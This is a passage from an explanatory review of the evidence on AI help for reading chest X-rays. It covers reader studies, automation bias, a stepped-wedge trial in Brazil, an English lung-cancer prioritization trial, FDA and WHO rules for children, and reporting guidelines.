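The calculation assumes that doctors treat every child with a positive result and no others. In practice they also use their own judgement, which the model may change.

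### Doctors with the model's answer in front of them

Ho, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, measured how a model's help affects the way people read films. At a hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, 18 readers looked for pneumothorax on 125 films of patients with a mean age of 66, rating each film from 0 (definitely no) to 4 (definitely yes). A month later they repeated the task with the output of Lunit INSIGHT CXR beside each film. Alone, the program had an AUC of 0.965.

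| Readers (three in each group) | AUC alone | AUC with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified radiologists | 0.908 | 0.933 | 0.025 |
| Senior radiology residents | 0.850 | 0.889 | 0.039 |
| Senior radiographers, who take the X-rays | 0.840 | 0.879 | 0.039 |
| Junior radiology residents | 0.777 | 0.864 | 0.087 |
| Doctors in general postgraduate training | 0.711 | 0.832 | 0.121 |
| Junior radiographers | 0.607 | 0.837 | 0.230 |

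Nobody could have predicted these gains from the program's own score of 0.965, since junior radiographers gained nine times as much as radiologists from the same program. No group reached 0.965 even with the program's help, so every group would have scored higher by copying its output. On one film, some junior radiographers mistook a skin fold for a pneumothorax and still called it one after seeing the program's output.

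The gain also depends on which films the model gets right. A doctor might find 70 of 100 pneumonias, and a model 80. If the model's 80 include 25 of the 30 the doctor missed, the doctor could find up to 95 with its help. If they are the doctor's 70 plus another 10, the doctor could find at most 80. A doctor who kept the original 70 and accepted three in five of the correct alerts for missed pneumonias would find 85 in the first case and 76 in the second, although the model's sensitivity is 80% in both.

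The gains measured in Kaohsiung may be slightly overstated. Every reader worked without the AI first and with it second, so practice could have contributed, and the team deliberately chose many difficult films. Having half of the readers start with the AI would have helped separate its effect from that of practice.

A study closer to ordinary hospital work found no overall gain in accuracy with AI, according to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy*. At the Technical University of Munich, five radiologists read the chest X-rays of 1,200 consecutive patients, once alone and once with each of four commercial programs. For fluid around the lung and for nodules, several pairings of radiologist and program did worse than the radiologist alone because they raised more false alarms. Three of the five radiologists read faster with AI, by 6 to 17 seconds per case. Four felt more confident,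 which isn't clearly a benefit when overall accuracy didn't improve.

A clinic can't assume it knows which of its doctors the AI will help. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks and found that years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI did not reliably predict who would benefit. This is compatible with the Kaohsiung result, which might suggest giving the AI to the least experienced staff, because everyone in the larger study was a radiologist, while the Kaohsiung readers ranged from specialists to radiographers in their first year.

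### Errors the doctor would not have made

People tend to accept a computer's suggestion even when they have good reason to doubt it, which researchers call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

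Those suggestions on mammograms were simulated, and users might soon stop trusting a program that was wrong 30% of the time. But *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites evidence that clinicians, including experts, also followed wrong advice on chest radiographs, even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a study of radiography, reports smaller effects. Participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, with a fall of 9.6 points among students. If the overall figures held everywhere, the feedback would raise average accuracy as long as the AI was right on more than about 26% of examinations. A very poor model could therefore improve the average while causing many new mistakes.

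On a baby's film, such a mistake might be a healthy thymus that the AI labels as consolidation. A doctor who would otherwise have recognized the thymus may accept the label and prescribe antibiotics. To detect these errors, researchers have to record each doctor's answer before and after the AI's output appears. A rise from 80 to 85 correct answers in 100 could mean that the output led doctors to correct five mistakes and make no new ones, or to correct 15 and make ten new ones.

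Some studies also measure what doctors would do next. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), emergency doctors in Türkiye said whether they would order a CT scan, before and after an AI alert. They ordered more scans after the alert, mostly for patients who really had a pneumothorax. In subtle cases, they chose a scan after the alert for about two-thirds of the pneumothoraces they had first missed. But the researchers included only films on which the AI was right, so the study can't show how many needless scans or missed cases a wrong answer would cause. The films came from real patients, but the scan orders were hypothetical, and the researchers did not track the patients' outcomes.

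### LuAna, a trial in working clinics

In 2026, researchers in Brazil began testing an AI tool called LuAna with general practitioners and other doctors who are not radiologists. da Silva, de Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, describe the plan. It is a stepped-wedge trial, in which every site starts without the AI and switches to it at a randomly chosen time. With three cities, it would look like this:

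| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City A | Doctor alone | With AI | With AI | With AI |
| City B | Doctor alone | Doctor alone | With AI | With AI |
| City C | Doctor alone | Doctor alone | Doctor alone | With AI |

Researchers can compare each city with its own past and with cities that haven't started using AI yet. They need both comparisons because the months with AI come later on average. If doctors were improving with practice, or an outbreak made the films easier to read, a simple before-and-after comparison would make the improvement look like an effect of the AI. LuAna has nine cities in three batches, and the analysis adjusts for calendar time.

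The conditions are realistic. Doctors may photograph a printed film on a light box with a phone. During the AI months, they record their own reading before seeing the program's scores and a heat map, and can then revise it. Two chest radiologists set the reference standard without seeing the doctor's or the AI's answer, and a more senior one settles disagreements. The team planned for a rise in correct readings from 67% to 77%.

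LuAna enrols only patients aged 18 or over, and the team trained its models on adults. The trial will not measure illness or deaths. The ethics statement describes no change to patients' treatment, so the trial mainly tests whether doctors in real clinics read films better. One definition of the main outcome is generous, because it counts a success when the doctor correctly identifies any of five findings. A doctor who spotted fluid around the lung but missed the consolidation beside it could still succeed. The protocol gives January 2027 as the expected date for results.

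### A completed trial: faster reports, but no faster diagnosis

The largest recent trial shows how an improvement can fail to reach patients. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 chest X-rays from five groups of English hospitals. The patients' mean age was 59. On randomly chosen days, the AI moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the radiologists' queue.

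| Median time from X-ray | With prioritization | Without |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| To the start of treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. The researchers think hospitals lacked the capacity to act on the faster reports. Getting a report 13 hours sooner makes little difference if the patient then waits weeks for a scan. In an earlier study by some of the same team, radiographers reported films immediately and sent patients for a CT scan the same day, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 to 32 days.

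The trial doesn't show whether the AI helps radiologists find more cancers, because they could see its output on every day of the trial. Of the 558 patients with lung cancer, 53 had a film that the radiologist had reported as normal and the AI had flagged, so there may be some benefit. But the AI also creates work, because it disagreed with the radiologist's report on 30% of films. The abstract gives 6,750 disagreements where a finding needed action, but that figure includes 1,756 that nobody reviewed. The paper's table lists 4,994, or 19% of the disagreements that were reviewed.

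A result for one product may not apply to another. EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models* reports that the sensitivity of seven programs tested on the same British X-rays ranged from 21% to 78%. NICE, which advises England's health service on treatments and technology, wants evidence on how accurate clinicians are when they use such software, what its errors lead to, and whether it saves time.

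Random assignment doesn't help much if the groups are tiny. *From Bench to Bedside* (2025) randomly assigned six radiologists to work with or without AI-drafted chest X-ray reports. With three people in each group, one unusually fast reader could decide the result.

### Still no trial in children

No one seems to have completed a randomized trial of chest X-ray AI in children. *AI-driven diagnosis of pneumococcal infections in children* reports none for infections with pneumococcus, a common cause of bacterial pneumonia. It also reports no study of whether AI changes doctors' behaviour or children's health, and no economic evaluation. Its search was informal and may have missed some studies, but a large trial would be hard to overlook.

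One reason may be the size of the trial needed. A simple trial would need about 310 films in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting LuAna's hoped-for rise from 67% to 77%. To have the same chance of detecting a fall in failed treatments from 5% to 4%, it would need about 6,700 children in each group, and more if it randomized whole clinics. Most children with pneumonia recover, so even a very useful model can prevent only a small number of bad outcomes.

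There is also little evidence on cost. da Silva and colleagues cite economic models from Pakistan in which AI triage for tuberculosis cut diagnostic costs by about 20% to 40%, mainly by avoiding laboratory tests. The savings were largest where tuberculosis was common and clinics screened many people. They may not carry over to childhood pneumonia, because doctors seldom have a confirmatory test for it that AI could help them avoid.

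### What regulators and the WHO accept for children

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears a device for a stated purpose and group of patients, according to *An FDA Guide on Indications for Use and Device Reporting* (2023). That group seldom clearly includes children. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examined 952 submissions for AI devices of all kinds from 1995 to 2024. Only 42 devices had specific labelling for children, and five were exclusively for them, according to Baylor College of Medicine's *Beyond the label* (2026). Nearly 60% gave no age information. In radiology, 18 of 723 devices had specific labelling for children, according to AuntMinnie's *Physicians prod U.S. FDA for pediatric AI regulatory carveout*.

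Other counts are higher. *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (2024) lists 149 of 876 devices as authorized for children, probably because it used a looser definition. Even authorization for children is weak evidence that a device works in them. Laborie and colleagues report that only 28 of the 149 devices had validation data that included children. Another 22 had data from adults only, and there was no information for the rest.

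Nearly all AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but doesn't usually have to show that patients do better. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns against treating the number of authorized devices as evidence of performance or safety.

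Doctors can still use an adult product on a child. According to Laborie and colleagues, the American College of Radiology warned in 2022 that adult-trained triage tools could push important findings in children down the queue. Children's products are scarce partly because hospitals take fewer images of children and developers have less to gain (AuntMinnieEurope, *Review highlights opportunities and risks of AI in pediatric imaging*).

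The WHO has gone further than most authorities in accepting AI, but only for people aged 15 or over. Its guidelines allow software to replace human readers of chest X-rays in screening and triage for tuberculosis. WHO (2022) made this a conditional recommendation based on low-certainty evidence, and WHO (2025) kept the age limit. In June 2025, the WHO approved six products for tuberculosis screening (EATG, *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB*, 2025).

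For children under 15 who have been in close contact with someone with tuberculosis, WHO's *3.4 Tools for systematic screening for TB disease among children and adolescents* recommends checking symptoms, taking a chest X-ray, or both. WHO's permission to use AI in place of a human reader doesn't cover those X-rays.

### What researchers should report

Several guidelines list what a paper on medical AI should contain. Which one applies depends on the kind of study:

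| Guideline | Kind of study | Examples of what it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIM | AI in medical imaging | Source of the images, how the team divided them, the reference standard, details of the model |
| STARD-AI | Diagnostic accuracy | How patients entered the study, the model's version and threshold, the reference standard, the counts behind the scores |
| DECIDE-AI | Early use with real clinicians | Who used the system and how, its effect on their work, errors and harms |
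| SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI | Trial protocols and trial results | How the AI fits into care, who handles its inputs and outputs, how the team analyses its errors |

Following reporting guidelines such as CLAIM would answer many of the questions that papers on children's X-rays leave open, such as whether a child's films appeared in both the training and the test set. The 2024 version of CLAIM also recommends the term "reference standard" instead of "ground truth", because the "truth" is often only an opinion. But these guidelines cover only reporting, so a team can follow every item and still have tested its model on the wrong patients.

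### Where there is no radiologist

Many small hospitals and health centres have an X-ray machine but nobody trained to read the films. A model used there only has to improve on the care the child would otherwise get.

Yang and colleagues report that an estimated 52% of children under five with tuberculosis go undiagnosed, untreated or unreported, so a model that finds only some of these children could still save lives. *AI-driven diagnosis of pneumococcal infections in children* adds that an immediate reading could let a clinic start antibiotics the same day or spare the child a long journey to a hospital.

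Net benefit can show how good such a model has to be. CAD4Kids had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 80% at a large hospital. The table applies those figures to 1,000 children, 200 of whom have pneumonia. It compares the model with the specialist readers from the earlier example and with an invented local clinician (sensitivity 60%, specificity 70%).

| | Pneumonias found | False alarms | Net benefit at a 5% threshold | Net benefit at a 10% threshold |
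|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist readers | 170 | 120 | 0.164 | 0.157 |
| Model | 152 | 160 | 0.144 | 0.134 |
| Local clinician | 120 | 240 | 0.107 | 0.093 |
| Antibiotics for every child | 200 | 800 | 0.158 | 0.111 |

The model is worse than the specialists and much better than the clinician. But where untreated pneumonia is likely to kill, doctors may reasonably treat a child who has only a very small chance of having it. If they would treat at a chance below about 7%, giving every child antibiotics beats following the model, at least if we ignore the wider harm from antibiotic resistance. A fair test therefore has to compare the model with what the clinic would otherwise do, which may be to treat almost everyone.

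A model may well also be less accurate in a small clinic than in the large hospital where it was tested. A model trained in Guangzhou missed half of the pneumonias in Ibadan, and a clinic without a radiologist has nobody to notice such a failure. Muringathuparambil and colleagues add that the places with the most to gain from AI often have unreliable internet and old equipment. They think AI is most likely to help soon with narrow tasks, such as checking image quality, locating tubes and flagging grossly abnormal films. They regard most current systems for children's chest imaging as research tools or limited assistants.

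In the smallest clinics, usual care may not include an X-ray. International strategies for childhood pneumonia encourage health workers to diagnose it from the child's symptoms and breathing, partly because X-rays are expensive and expose children to radiation. An AI system would be worthwhile there only if it improved on that examination enough to justify the X-ray machine, the staff and the radiation as well as the software.
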